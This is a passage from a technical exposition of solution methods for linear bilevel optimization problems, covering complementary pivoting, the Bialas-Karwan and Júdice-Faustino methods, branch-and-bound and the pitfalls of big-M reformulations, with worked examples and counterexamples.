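| C (Clarke) | the product is not negative | (−1, −1) | raise a or b |
| A | at least one is not negative | (1, −1) | raise b |

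So a solver that guarantees only C-stationarity may stop at a point that can obviously be improved. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the leader minimizes (a − 1)² + b³ + b². One specialized method, started from a = 0 and b = 0.5, moves to b = 0.15, then to b ≈ 0.023, and converges rapidly to (0, 0). That point is M-stationary and has value 1, but the optimum is (1, 0), with value 0.

A point is B-stationary if no feasible direction improves the objective to first order. A solver should ideally test for this, but doing so may require solving 2ᵏ linear programs when a and b are both zero in k pairs. Strong stationarity implies B-stationarity and is easier to check, but some local optima are not strongly stationary. Ye shows, without assuming any constraint qualification, that if the follower's problem is linear and the leader has no constraints of her own, every local optimum of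 the bilevel problem is strongly stationary for at least one valid λ.

### Relaxing the complementarity conditions

A common remedy is to replace ab ≤ 0 with ab ≤ t for a small positive t, solve the problem, and repeat with smaller t. The relaxed problem generally satisfies the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition. For a linear follower with m constraints, the gap between the follower's primal and dual objective values is then at most mt, so the leader may assume a reply that is up to mt worse for the follower than his best one. In the running example with t = 0.1, the leader can reach a value of about 5.53 near the true optimum, slightly better than the correct value of 39/7 ≈ 5.57. The difference vanishes as t goes to zero.

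Relaxation also removes the false optimum on the roof. With λ₂ = 1, the left slope may now have a slack of up to t, so the leader can move slightly to the right. She can then lower λ₂ a little, which allows more slack, and repeat these steps until she reaches x = 2.

In general, the guarantees are weaker. Kim and colleagues report that the basic scheme converges to C-stationary points, even if the solver finds an exact solution for each t. A later scheme typically reaches M-stationary points with exact solutions, but only C-stationary ones with the approximate solutions that solvers return in practice. Such results also assume constraint qualifications designed for complementarity problems. *Optimality conditions for bilevel programs via Moreau envelope reformulation* (2023) notes that even one of the weakest of these qualifications may fail when the follower has more than one valid λ.

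Penalty methods instead add π times the sum of the products ab to the leader's objective. A large enough finite π can give the exact answer if the solution is strongly stationary, but π has to grow without limit if the solution is only B-stationary.

Kim and colleagues knew of only one algorithm that is guaranteed to reach B-stationary points from any starting point. At each step, it linearizes the objective and constraints but keeps the complementarity conditions, then uses a pivoting method to find a local solution. It could still stop at the top of the roof, because with λ₂ = 1 that point is a local optimum of the reformulation and therefore B-stationary.

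## Complementary pivoting

When the follower's problem is linear, the complementarity conditions are the only nonlinear part of the KKT reformulation. Pivoting methods enforce these conditions much as the simplex method enforces nonnegativity, by allowing only pivots that keep the product of each multiplier and its constraint's slack at zero. This works well for a problem without a leader, but it is not guaranteed to solve a problem with one.

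### The linear complementarity problem

Given a square matrix M and a vector q, the **linear complementarity problem** is to find vectors w and z with

w = q + Mz, w ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 and wᵢzᵢ = 0 for every i.

There is no objective. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ ways to decide which member of each pair is zero, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. Murty, in *Algorithm for QP thro' LCP*, gives a small example:

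w₁ = −5 + 2z₁ + z₂,  w₂ = −6 + z₁ + 2z₂.

Lemke's method, from 1965, adds an artificial variable z₀ to the right-hand side of each equation and then drives it to zero:

1. Start with z = 0 and the smallest z₀ that makes w nonnegative. Here z₀ = 6, so w = (1, 0).
2. Since w₂ is zero, increase its partner z₂. Keeping w₂ at zero requires z₀ = 6 − 2z₂, which leaves w₁ = 1 − z₂. At z₂ = 1, w₁ reaches zero and z₀ is down to 4.
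3. Increase w₁'s partner, z₁. Keeping w₁ and w₂ at zero requires z₂ = 1 + z₁ and z₀ = 4 − 3z₁. At z₁ = 4/3, z₀ reaches zero, and z = (4/3, 7/3) with w = (0, 0) solves the problem.

The method always increases the partner of the variable that has just dropped to zero. This keeps every product at zero, and unless two variables reach zero together, there is only one possible next step. The textbook chapter *The Complementary Pivot Algorithm* uses a comparison by B. C. Eaves to explain why the path must end. A man runs through a haunted house where every room with a ghost has exactly two doors, and each door locks behind him. He can never return to a room he has left, so he ends up either in a room without a ghost or outside the house.

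The room without a ghost corresponds to a solution. Ending up outside corresponds to a **secondary ray**, where the entering variable can increase without limit and no other variable reaches zero. The method then fails, and in general the failure does not show whether a solution exists.

How the method breaks ties can determine whether it terminates. The same chapter describes a problem constructed by M. M. Kostreva that has three pairs and exactly one solution. On this problem, if the method always breaks ties by choosing the topmost row, it returns to an earlier basis and repeats the same pivots forever. A lexicographic rule, which breaks ties by comparing further columns of the tableau, prevents this.

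### Which matrices are safe

Whether a secondary ray means anything depends on M. Murty lists two important cases:

- M is a P-matrix if all its principal minors (the determinants of the submatrices that use the same rows and columns) are positive. The problem then has exactly one solution for every q, and Lemke's method finds it.
- M is copositive-plus if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z ≥ 0, and (M + Mᵀ)z = 0 whenever such a z gives zᵀMz = 0. A secondary ray then proves that no w and z satisfy even the linear constraints.

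The second case includes every positive semidefinite matrix, so it covers the optimality conditions of every linear or convex quadratic program. *The Linear Complementarity Problem* defines a broader class of matrices for which the method either finds a solution or shows that none exists. This class also covers two-player games with payoff tables. According to *A direct reduction of PPAD Lemke-verified linear complementarity problems to bimatrix games* (2013), almost all known safe classes fall into two groups, and in one of them the method succeeds because a secondary ray cannot occur.

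A linear follower's problem is safe as long as x is fixed. Let him minimize dᵀy subject to Cx + Dy ≥ b and y ≥ 0, with multipliers λ for the first set of constraints and μ for y ≥ 0. His optimality conditions are

s = (Cx − b) + Dy,  μ = d − Dᵀλ,

with s, μ, λ and y nonnegative and every product λᵢsᵢ and yⱼμⱼ equal to zero. This is a linear complementarity problem with z = (λ, y), and zᵀMz = λᵀDy − yᵀDᵀλ = 0 for every z. M is therefore positive semidefinite, and Lemke's method either finds a best reply or proves that he has none.

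When x varies and the leader's objective must reach some target, neither the leader's variables nor the slack of the target constraint have partners. If one of them drops to zero, Lemke's rule does not determine the next pivot. Kolstad shows how dummy variables can restore the square form, but the dummy paired with the target puts a −1 on the diagonal of M. If that dummy is 1 and every other variable is 0, zᵀMz is −1, so M is neither copositive nor a P-matrix.

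The target makes the problem NP-hard. With neither a target nor coupling constraints, one can solve the problem by fixing any x for which the follower has a reply and then solving the follower's linear program.

### Bialas and Karwan's parametric method

Bialas, Karwan and Shaw nevertheless proposed a pivoting method for this harder problem in a 1980 report, and Bialas and Karwan published it in *Two-Level Linear Programming*. They called it the parametric complementary pivot algorithm. For a leader who maximizes, it works as follows:

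1. Set a target T and add the constraint that the leader's objective is at least T.
2. Write down the follower's optimality conditions, with a small multiple εyⱼ added to the equation for each yⱼ. This is equivalent to subtracting (ε/2)(y₁² + y₂² + …) from the objective he maximizes, and makes the conditions look like those of a quadratic program.
3. Solve the single-level relaxation. If its solution violates one of the follower's optimality conditions, add an artificial variable r to make up the difference.
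4. Pivot to reduce r, never letting both members of a pair be positive.
5. If r reaches zero, the point is bilevel-feasible and meets the target. Raise T above the leader's value there and repeat.
6. If no allowed pivot reduces r, stop and take the last solution found as optimal.

The method became popular, and according to Ben-Ayed and Blair, most papers on new algorithms used it as a benchmark for speed. The weak point is step 6, which treats a failure to find a solution as proof that there is none.

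### A target the method misses

Ben-Ayed and Blair show this with a problem that has one leader variable. The leader maximizes 1.5x + 6y₁ + y₂ and the follower maximizes y₁ + 5y₂, with all variables nonnegative and

x + 3y₁ + y₂ ≤ 5,  2x + y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 5,  x ≤ 1.

The follower gains most from y₂, so he replies with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = (5 − 2x)/3. The leader's value is then 5/3 + 5x/6, which is largest at x = 1, where y = (0, 1) and she gets 2.5. Any x from 0.4 to 1 therefore meets a target of 2.

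With ε = 0.01, the follower's optimality conditions are

0.01y₁ + 3λ₁ + λ₂ − μ₁ = 1,
0.01y₂ + λ₁ + 3λ₂ − μ₂ + r = 5.

The relaxation's optimum is x = 0 and y = (5/3, 0). Since y₁ is positive, μ₁ must be zero, and since the second constraint is slack, λ₂ must be zero. The first equation gives λ₁ = 0.328, and r has to make up the remaining 4.672 in the second equation. The pivots are as follows, where v is the amount by which the leader exceeds her target.

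| Enters | Leaves | (y₁, y₂), with x = 0 | Leader's value | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | (1.667, 0) | 10 | 4.672 |
| y₂ | s₂ | (1.25, 1.25) | 8.75 | 4.658 |
| λ₂ | λ₁ | (1.25, 1.25) | 8.75 | 2.025 |
| s₁ | v | (0.059, 1.647) | 2 | 1.985 |

At the last point, only increasing μ₁ would reduce r, but μ₁ cannot enter the basis while its complement y₁ is positive. The method stops and reports that the leader cannot get 2.

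Raising x to 0.4 would bring y₁ down to zero, after which μ₁ could enter and remove r entirely. But raising x increases r from 1.9853 to 1.9860, and the method accepts only pivots that reduce r. The perturbation causes this increase. With ε = 0, r would stay at 2, so the pivot would still not qualify. Ben-Ayed and Blair point out that the method would also have succeeded if x had entered first instead of y₂, but they warn that such fixes may not be available in larger problems.

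Bialas, Karwan and Shaw modelled their convergence proof on Wolfe's 1959 proof for quadratic programs. Ben-Ayed and Blair found that one step, condition (e), does not follow for the bilevel system as its counterpart does in Wolfe's paper, so the proof is invalid. In a single decision maker's optimality conditions, each nonnegative variable has a partner that can enter after it leaves. In the last pivot in the table, the variable that left was v, which has no partner. Without the target, y₁ would have left instead, at y = (0, 5/3), and its partner μ₁ could have entered next.

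Points where r reaches zero are still useful because they are bilevel-feasible if ε is small enough. The method is a heuristic that can supply an incumbent but can't prove it optimal.

### Bard's grid search

Ben-Ayed and Blair reached the same verdict on a second method, which Bard had published in 1983 in *An Efficient Point Algorithm for a Linear Two-Stage Optimization Problem*. It replaces the bilevel problem with a linear program that maximizes a weighted sum of the two objectives,

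t·(leader's objective) + (1 − t)·(follower's objective),

and varies t between 0 and 1. Bard claimed that for some t the solution of this program also solves the bilevel problem.

In the counterexample, the leader maximizes x + y and the follower maximizes −y, subject to 4x + 3y ≥ 19, x + 2y ≤ 11 and 3x + y ≤ 13. The feasible region is a triangle.

| Vertex | Leader's objective | Follower's objective | Weighted sum | Bilevel-feasible? |
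|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7 | −4 | 11t − 4 | no |
| (1, 5) | 6 | −5 | 11t − 5 | yes, optimal |
| (4, 1) | 5 | −1 | 6t − 1 | yes |

The search starts at t = 1 with (3, 4), which is not bilevel-feasible. When t falls to 3/5, (4, 1) has the same weighted sum as (3, 4), and the search accepts it. The true optimum, (1, 5), has a weighted sum 1 below that of (3, 4) for every t, so the search never selects it.

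Both players would prefer (3, 4) to (1, 5). The leader cannot get (3, 4) because once she chooses x = 3, the follower does better by lowering y to 7/3. The solution of a bilevel problem can therefore be worse for both players than another feasible point, and a weighted sum with t strictly between 0 and 1 never selects such a point. Al-Khayyal and Marcotte independently found problems with the method. Ben-Ayed and Blair still thought it fast enough to be worth using for a bound in branch-and-bound, although it gives no solution if stopped early.

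### Júdice and Faustino's repair

The idea of a moving target is sound if an exact method decides whether each target is attainable. In 1992 Júdice and Faustino, in *A Sequential LCP Method for Bilevel Linear Programming*, combined pivoting with an enumeration tree to do this. Their leader minimizes, so the target falls. The first round has no target and finds any bilevel-feasible point. If Vₖ₋₁ is the leader's value at the latest point, the next target is

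Tₖ = Vₖ₋₁ − γ|Vₖ₋₁|,

where γ is a small positive number such as 0.001. The method stops when no bilevel-feasible point has a value of Tₖ or less. The true optimum V* is then above Tₖ, so

0 ≤ Vₖ₋₁ − V* ≤ γ|Vₖ₋₁|.

With γ = 0.001, the gap between the last solution's value and the optimum is at most 0.1% of the last solution's value. The formula fails if the leader's value is zero, because the target then does not change. Lowering the target by a fixed amount avoids this.

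For each target, the search starts from a vertex of the linear constraints and branches on a pair, such as λ₁ and s₁, by minimizing one of its members with a linear program. If the minimum is zero, the search fixes that variable at zero and continues. If the minimum is positive, that branch has no solution. At each node, a simplex-type procedure also tries to reduce the sum of the products of all the pairs to zero, which often produces a solution before the tree grows large. Only the target changes between rounds, so each round can start from the previous round's final basis.

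Suppose the first round in the running example finds (39/7, 3/7), the local optimum with value 57/7 ≈ 8.14. With γ = 0.001, the next target is about 8.135. No point on that segment meets it, so the search has to set s₁ = 0, which leads to the other segment. Pivots that keep the products at zero then reach (3/7, 6/7), with value 39/7 ≈ 5.571, and the target becomes about 5.566. Three dead ends show that this target is out of reach:

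- The smallest possible s₁ is 0.013, so s₁ cannot be zero and λ₁ must be.
- With λ₁ = 0, the smallest possible s₂ is about 1.50.
- With λ₁ = 0, the multiplier equation λ₂ = 1 + 6λ₃ + 3λ₄ makes λ₂ at least 1.

Neither member of the second pair can be zero, so no solution exists. This proves that 39/7 is within 0.0056 of the optimum, a proof the parametric method does not provide.

### How it performed

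Júdice and Faustino tested the method on sparse problems with up to 150 follower variables and 300 leader variables. The last targets were usually the hardest to attain or rule out, but a slightly lower target was often much easier, so they capped the number of pivots for each target. If the search reaches the cap, it lowers the target by a larger fraction, 1% or 5%, and continues without a cap. If the lower target is unattainable, the error bound is correspondingly weaker.

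The table shows the effect of different caps, with γ = 0.001. In the problems whose names start with TPG, the players' objectives conflict.

| Problem | Complementary pairs | Cap | Pivots to reach the final solution | Total pivots | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPG4 | 100 | 500 | 730 | 1,068 | 1% |
| TPG4 | 100 | 1,500 | 730 | 2,212 | 0.1% |
| TPN7 | 300 | 500 | 4,763 | 6,657 | 1% |
| TPN7 | 300 | 3,000 | 2,541 | 4,979 | 0.1% |
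| TPG7 | 300 | 500 | 2,498 | 4,257 | 1% |
| TPG7 | 300 | 4,500 | 2,498 | 7,018 | 0.1% |
| TPN8 | 300 | 500 | 2,380 | 6,910 | 1% |
| TPN8 | 300 | 1,500 | 5,166 | 10,621 | 1% |
| TPG8 | 300 | 500 | 7,879 | 8,843 | 5% |
| TPG8 | 300 | 4,500 | 7,879 | 13,016 | 5% |

On TPG7, the method reached its final solution after 2,498 pivots and needed another 4,520 to prove that it was within 0.1% of the optimum. The solutions for TPG4 and TPN7 were global optima, but the one for TPN8 with a cap of 500 was not.

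Júdice and Faustino also compared their sequential method with Bard and Moore's branch-and-bound algorithm, allowing each 20,000 pivots per problem. Branch-and-bound was competitive on small problems, and sometimes faster, but it was much slower on larger ones and failed to finish some of them. Giving it the sequential method's solution as a starting incumbent helped on larger problems, but it was still slower. The sequential method found the global optimum in more than 60% of the test problems. The true share may be higher, because branch-and-bound could not confirm the optimum for every problem.

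Later experience was similar. The survey *Optimization with Linear Complementarity Constraints* reports that the sequential method usually finds a global optimum but has difficulty proving that it is optimal. The enumeration can stop at the first solution it finds, but it has to close every branch to show that a target is unattainable. The survey calls such enumeration almost impractical when the linear constraints have solutions but none satisfies the complementarity conditions, as in the final round.

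### Fast local solutions

Pivoting is much faster if a local optimum is enough. Campêlo and Scheimberg (2005), in *A Simplex Approach for Finding Local Solutions of a Linear Bilevel Program*, alternate between the follower's multipliers and the leader's decision:

1. Start from a feasible point, such as the relaxation's optimum, and solve the follower's dual at its x to get multipliers.
2. Hold those multipliers fixed and find the leader's best point among those where every product is zero. This is a linear program, and its solution is bilevel-feasible.
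3. Look for an edge from that point that improves the leader's objective and keeps the products at zero for some other valid multipliers. If there is one, switch to those multipliers and return to step 2.

Step 3 moves the positive multiplier from the left slope to the right one, which lets the method get past the false optimum at the top of the roof. Step 2 then continues to the true optimum at (2, 1).

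The method can still stop at a local optimum that is not global. In Campêlo and Scheimberg's example, the leader maximizes −x + 2y₁ − 20y₂. Her value rises from −8 to −4.75 and then to 0, where the method stops at x = 2 and y = (1, 0). No nearby feasible point is better, but x = 0 with the same y would give her 2.

On 384 random problems with 50 to 200 variables, the method found a local optimum in less than a millisecond each time on a 1.7 GHz processor. None of these problems had degenerate vertices in the constraint polyhedron. At such a vertex, the method may stop without determining whether the point is a local optimum. Campêlo and Scheimberg call for more tests on problems with degenerate vertices.

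A related simplex method keeps the complementarity products at zero throughout and stops at an M-stationary point. *Optimization with Linear Complementarity Constraints* describes an extension by Fang, Leyffer and Munson that guarantees a B-stationary point and seems to outperform other local techniques, including penalty and relaxation methods.

These local solutions are also good starting points for an exact search, since a good incumbent lets it discard more branches. Campêlo and Scheimberg report that the first two steps of their method, which require solving only two linear programs, have improved branch-and-bound algorithms. Júdice and Faustino suggest running the sequential method until it has used about ten pivots per complementary pair on a single target, then passing the best solution to branch-and-bound. Branch-and-bound was still unreliable on larger problems, which they attribute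 to its weak lower bounds.

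## Branch-and-bound, and handing the problem to an integer-programming solver

When the follower's problem is linear, each complementarity condition requires either the constraint's slack or its multiplier to be zero. Choosing one of the two for every constraint turns the KKT reformulation into a linear program. Branch-and-bound searches through these choices and tries to rule out most of them in groups. In a 1981 paper, Fortuny-Amat and McCarl sketched such a search and also expressed the choices as 0-1 variables, so that ordinary integer-programming software could do the searching. Most people now use the second approach, which can return a wrong answer without warning.

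### Splitting on a violated condition

The version in Beck and colleagues' book keeps a list of linear programs to solve. For a leader who minimizes, it works as follows:

1. Put the KKT reformulation on the list without its complementarity conditions. This is the single-level relaxation plus the multiplier constraints Dᵀλ = d and λ ≥ 0.
2. Take a program off the list and solve it. If it is infeasible, or its value is no better than the incumbent's, discard it.
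3. If the solution satisfies every complementarity condition, it is bilevel-feasible and becomes the new incumbent.
4. Otherwise, choose a constraint i whose multiplier and slack are both positive. Put two copies of the program on the list, one with sᵢ = 0 added and one with λᵢ = 0 added.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty. The incumbent is then optimal. If there is no incumbent, the problem is infeasible.

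In the running example, the first program gives (3, 0), with value 3 and, say, λ = (1, 0, 0, 0). The first constraint has a slack of 6, so the search splits on it. Adding s₁ = 0 gives (3/7, 6/7), which satisfies every condition and becomes the incumbent, with value 39/7. Adding λ₁ = 0 gives (3, 0) again, now with λ₂ = 1 and s₂ = 3, so the search splits on the second constraint. With s₂ = 0 the best point is (39/7, 3/7), whose value of 57/7 is worse than the incumbent's. With λ₂ = 0 there are no valid multipliers, because λ₁ + λ₂ must be at least 1, so the search ends after five linear programs with 39/7 proved optimal.

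The method is exact because a split never loses a solution, since every bilevel-feasible point has multipliers for which sᵢ = 0 or λᵢ = 0. Discarding a program is also safe because adding conditions to it cannot improve its optimal value. Each split settles one more constraint, so with m follower constraints the search ends after solving at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 linear programs.

If the search stops early, the lowest value among the programs still open is a lower bound on the optimum. The incumbent's value minus this bound is the **optimality gap**, the most by which the true optimum could improve on the incumbent.

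Beck and colleagues assume that the first linear program is bounded. If it isn't, the search can split on any constraint it has not yet settled. In the earlier example where the leader maximizes x + y and the follower chooses his lower limit, y = x, the first program is unbounded. The follower's only multiplier must be 1, so the branch with a zero multiplier is infeasible, and the branch with a zero slack gives the optimum, (2, 2). If a program is still unbounded after the search has settled every constraint, the bilevel problem is unbounded.

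### Depth-first and breadth-first search

Step 2 does not specify which program to take off the list. Beck and colleagues compare two rules on a problem where the leader minimizes 7x − 2y₁ + 3y₂ with x ≥ 0, and the follower minimizes 2y₁ − y₂ subject to

4x + y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3,  2x − 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 5,  3x − y₁ − 2y₂ ≤ 1,  y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

His multipliers must satisfy

2 + λ₁ = 2λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄,  λ₁ + 5λ₂ = 1 + 2λ₃ + λ₅,

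where λ₄ and λ₅ belong to y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another. Breadth-first search solves all the programs at one level before it goes deeper. The last two columns show when each rule solves each program.

| Added conditions | Best (x, y₁, y₂) | Value | Result | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 3, 0) | −6 | split on λ₄y₁ | 1 | 1 |
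| λ₄ = 0 | (0, 3, 0) | −6 | split on λ₂s₂ | 2 | 2 |
| λ₄ = λ₂ = 0 | | | infeasible | 3 | 4 |
| λ₄ = 0, s₂ = 0 | (0, 1.43, 1.57) | 1.86 | split on λ₅y₂ | 4 | 5 |
| λ₄ = λ₅ = 0, s₂ = 0 | (0, 1.43, 1.57) | 1.86 | split on λ₃s₃ | 5 | 8 |
| λ₄ = λ₅ = λ₃ = 0, s₂ = 0 | | | infeasible | 6 | 12 |
| λ₄ = λ₅ = 0, s₂ = s₃ = 0 | | | infeasible | 7 | 13 |
| λ₄ = 0, s₂ = y₂ = 0 | | | infeasible | 8 | 9 |
| y₁ = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | split on λ₁s₁ | 9 | 3 |
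| y₁ = 0, λ₁ = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | split on λ₂s₂ | 10 | 6 |
| y₁ = 0, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0 | | | infeasible | 11 | 10 |
| y₁ = 0, λ₁ = 0, s₂ = 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | optimal | 12 | 11 |
| y₁ = s₁ = 0 | (0.64, 0, 0.45) | 5.82 | bilevel-feasible | 13 | 7 |

Depth-first and breadth-first search each solve 13 linear programs and find the optimum, x = 0 and y = (0, 1), with value 3. Depth-first search has no incumbent until its twelfth program, which happens to give the optimum. Breadth-first search finds a solution with value 5.82 at its seventh program and the optimum at its eleventh.

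With the same splits, no other search order would have solved fewer programs. Every program that the search split has a value below 3, so even a search that started with the optimum as its incumbent would have had to solve all 13.

### Why the first bound is weak

The first program always has the same value as the single-level relaxation. The multipliers appear in it, but no constraint connects them to x and y, so they don't affect the leader's objective. Setting a multiplier to zero doesn't raise the bound, as the table shows for λ₄, λ₅ and λ₁, until so many are zero that no valid multipliers are left. Setting a slack to zero does restrict x and y, so it can raise the bound immediately.

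How much this matters depends on the problem. In the earlier example, the follower maximizes 30 variables yᵢ between 0 and 1, and the leader wants their sum to be small. The multiplier of yᵢ ≤ 1 has to be at least 1, so at each split the branch that sets that multiplier to zero is infeasible. The search finishes after solving 61 linear programs, whereas the Kth-best algorithm would reject about a billion vertices.

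The follower who replies with yᵢ = min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) is much harder to handle. Suppose the leader requires every yᵢ to be 0 and the n variables xᵢ to sum to n/2, where n is odd. This is impossible, because each xᵢ must then be 0 or 1 and n/2 isn't a whole number. But the linear programs stay feasible until more than half of the xᵢ are fixed at the same value, so the search has to close at least 2⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ² branches, which is more than two billion for n = 61.

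A better choice of split can make the tree smaller. Fortuny-Amat and McCarl proposed splitting on the most violated condition, meaning the one with the largest product λᵢsᵢ. In 1990 Bard and Moore tested this method on problems with a linear leader and a convex quadratic follower. *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* points out that the programs in the tree stay convex for such problems. They can become nonconvex if the follower's constraints contain products of the leader's and follower's variables.

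Hansen, Jaumard and Savard (1992) instead used rules based on which of the follower's constraints must be tight. If the follower wants to raise a variable, some constraint must be stopping him. In the running example, that constraint is y ≤ 2x or y ≤ 6 − x, so the search can split into s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 0. Those two programs give (3/7, 6/7) and (39/7, 3/7), and the proof takes three linear programs instead of five. Hansen and colleagues solved problems with 250 leader variables, the largest anyone had solved at the time.

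Another way to strengthen the bound is to add cuts, which are inequalities that every bilevel-feasible point satisfies but the current solution violates. In 2007 Audet, Savard and a co-author derived several kinds of cut from the violated conditions of the first program. In their small numerical study, adding cuts before the first split worked better than branching alone.

### Writing the choice with 0-1 variables

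Fortuny-Amat and McCarl's mixed-integer version gives each follower constraint a variable zᵢ that is 0 or 1 and replaces λᵢsᵢ = 0 with

λᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ,  sᵢ ≤ M(1 − zᵢ).

If zᵢ = 1, the slack must be zero, and if zᵢ = 0, the multiplier must be zero. The rest of the model is linear, so any mixed-integer solver accepts it. The solver also runs branch-and-bound, splitting on the zᵢ, and uses preprocessing, cuts and heuristics developed over decades.

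The big-M constant M must be large enough that at least one optimal solution, with some valid multipliers, satisfies all these inequalities. Salas notes that such an M always exists if the constraint polyhedron is bounded. The slacks are then bounded, and the multipliers can be taken from one of the finitely many vertices of the follower's dual. But it is hard to know how large M has to be.

### What a wrong M does to the running example

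Suppose one constant M bounds every slack and multiplier in the running example. On the first segment, where y = 2x, the third constraint has a slack of 3 + 11x. Since x is at least 3/7, this slack is at least 54/7 ≈ 7.71, so any smaller M removes the whole segment, including the optimum.

On the second segment, where y = 6 − x, the first slack is 3x − 6 and the third is 39 − 7x. As x increases, the first grows and the third shrinks, and both equal 7.5 at x = 4.5. So an M below 7.5 removes this segment as well.

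| M | Solver's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | infeasible | |
| 7.5 | (4.5, 1.5) | 13.5 |
| 7.7 | (4.57, 1.43) | 13.17 |
| 8 | (3/7, 6/7) | 39/7 ≈ 5.57 |

With M = 7.5 the solver reports an optimality gap of zero, because 13.5 is the optimum of the model it received. The point (4.5, 1.5) is also bilevel-feasible, so re-solving the follower's problem at x = 4.5 would not reveal the error.

A huge M, such as 10⁶, can instead let the solver accept a point that violates complementarity. Solvers accept a 0-1 variable that is within a small tolerance of a whole number, often about 10⁻⁵. With M = 10⁶ and z₁ = 10⁻⁶, the model allows λ₁ = 1 together with s₁ = 6. The solver treats z₁ as zero and can accept (3, 0), with value 3, which is the optimum of the relaxation but is not bilevel-feasible. A huge M also weakens the bounds, because a tiny fractional zᵢ is enough to switch off the complementarity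 condition.

Beck and colleagues recommend a separate constant for each slack and each multiplier, each as small as is safe. The constants for slacks are usually easy to find by using a linear program to maximize each slack over the relaxation. In the running example, this gives about 10.7, 4.7, 18.6 and 9.2.

The same approach does not work for multipliers. If the follower's feasible set is bounded, the set of valid multipliers is unbounded, so maximizing a multiplier over that set may give infinity. A constant of 1 would be enough here because the only vertices of the follower's dual are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), but a larger problem has too many vertices to list.

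### A check that passes the wrong answer

In practice many people find M by trial and error. They guess a value, solve the model and look for a slack or multiplier that has reached its limit. If they find one, they raise the limit and solve again; otherwise they accept the solution. This check would catch M = 7.5 in the running example, because two slacks equal 7.5.

Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, found the procedure in many papers on electricity markets and power grids, and constructed a problem on which it fails. The leader maximizes x + y with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, and the follower minimizes y subject to

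y ≥ 0,  x − 0.01y ≤ 1.

If the leader chooses x = 2, the follower has to choose y = 100, and the leader gets 102, her optimum. The multipliers must satisfy λ₁ + 0.01λ₂ = 1, and at the optimum λ₂ = 100.

Now suppose the limits are 200 for the slacks and 50 for the multipliers. Since λ₂ can't exceed 50, λ₁ must be at least 0.5, which forces y = 0 and therefore x ≤ 1. The model's optimum is x = 1 and y = 0, with value 1. Pineda and Morales solved it with more than 20 combinations of settings for the commercial solver CPLEX, and each time got this point with λ = (1, 0). No slack or multiplier is near its limit, so the point passes the check even though the true optimal value is 102. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number makes the loss arbitrarily large.

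The check fails because it covers only the solution the solver returned. A limit that is too small may exclude the correct solution and leave a wrong one with small multipliers.

Pineda and Morales recommend their earlier method, which finds a local solution of the KKT reformulation with a nonlinear solver and then chooses M based on the size of the multipliers at that solution. This worked well on a large set of random problems, but it has no guarantee either. In their counterexample, x = 1, y = 0 and λ = (1, 0) is a false local optimum of the kind described earlier, because y must be zero and x cannot exceed 1 as long as λ₁ stays positive. A nonlinear solver that stops there would return multipliers of about 1, so a limit of 50 would seem more than large enough.

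### Can a computer find a safe M?

Kleinert, Labbe and colleagues (2020), in *There's no free lunch*, studied two tests that would show that a given M is safe. The first checks whether M is large enough for every vertex of the follower's dual. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP. The second checks whether M keeps all the follower's optimal multipliers feasible for every x that the relaxation allows. They proved that this is as hard as solving the bilevel problem. Buchheim summarizes their work as showing that deciding whether a given M produces an equivalent model is coNP-complete.

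Kleinert and colleagues concluded that there was no hope of an efficient general method for verifying or computing a correct M. Buchheim points out that the second half doesn't follow. Their results rule out finding the smallest valid M efficiently, but a larger one might still be easy to compute, and he gives a formula for it. Write the follower's constraints as r equations with whole-number coefficients no larger than w, and let q be the largest coefficient in his objective. Then

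M = q(1 + r·r!·wʳ)

is large enough for the multipliers. He gives a similar but longer formula for the follower's variables, which in this form include the slacks.

For the running example, with r = 4, w = 6 and q = 1, the formula gives 124,417, although 1 would be enough. With ten constraints and coefficients up to 10, it gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁷, which has more digits than ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent exactly. The formula settles the theoretical question, but its values are too large to use.

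A safe M therefore has to come from knowledge of the application. In an electricity market, for example, a multiplier may be a price, so a legal price cap bounds it.

### Leaving the branching to the solver

Many solvers can enforce complementarity without an M. A **special ordered set of type 1** (SOS1) is a list of variables of which at most one may be nonzero. Declaring the pair (sᵢ, λᵢ) as an SOS1 lets the solver branch on it directly, as in the method at the start of this section. If the solver can prove bounds on both variables, it may instead convert the pair to the big-M form with a valid constant. Indicator constraints work similarly, using a 0-1 variable to force sᵢ = 0 when the variable is 1 and λᵢ = 0 when it is 0.

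Mohammadi, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *A New Computational Approach for Solving Linear Bilevel Programs*, propose a decomposition algorithm that also needs no M and still guarantees an optimal solution. They call its performance promising.

SOS1 branching on its own has the weak first bound described above. In 2020 Kleinert, Labbé, Plein and Schmidt published a cut that strengthens it by connecting the multipliers to x and y. The strong-duality inequality, dᵀy ≤ (b − Cx)ᵀλ, can't serve as a linear cut because it multiplies x by λ. Let Cᵢ⁻ be a lower bound on the term Cᵢx in constraint i, which a linear program can compute. Since the multipliers are not negative, replacing Cᵢx with Cᵢ⁻ can only increase the right-hand side. Every bilevel-feasible point, together with its optimal multipliers, therefore satisfies the linear inequality

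dᵀy ≤ (b − C⁻)ᵀλ.

*A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* prints the cut with upper bounds on Cᵢx and the inequality reversed, so its direction is worth checking before implementing it. The printed form is correct for a follower who maximizes subject to "at most" constraints. For the minimizing follower in the survey's notation, it already follows from weak duality, so it cuts off nothing.

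In the 13-program example, x lies between 0 and 7/11, so the cut is

2y₁ − y₂ ≤ (−5λ₁ − 41λ₂ + 10λ₃)/11.

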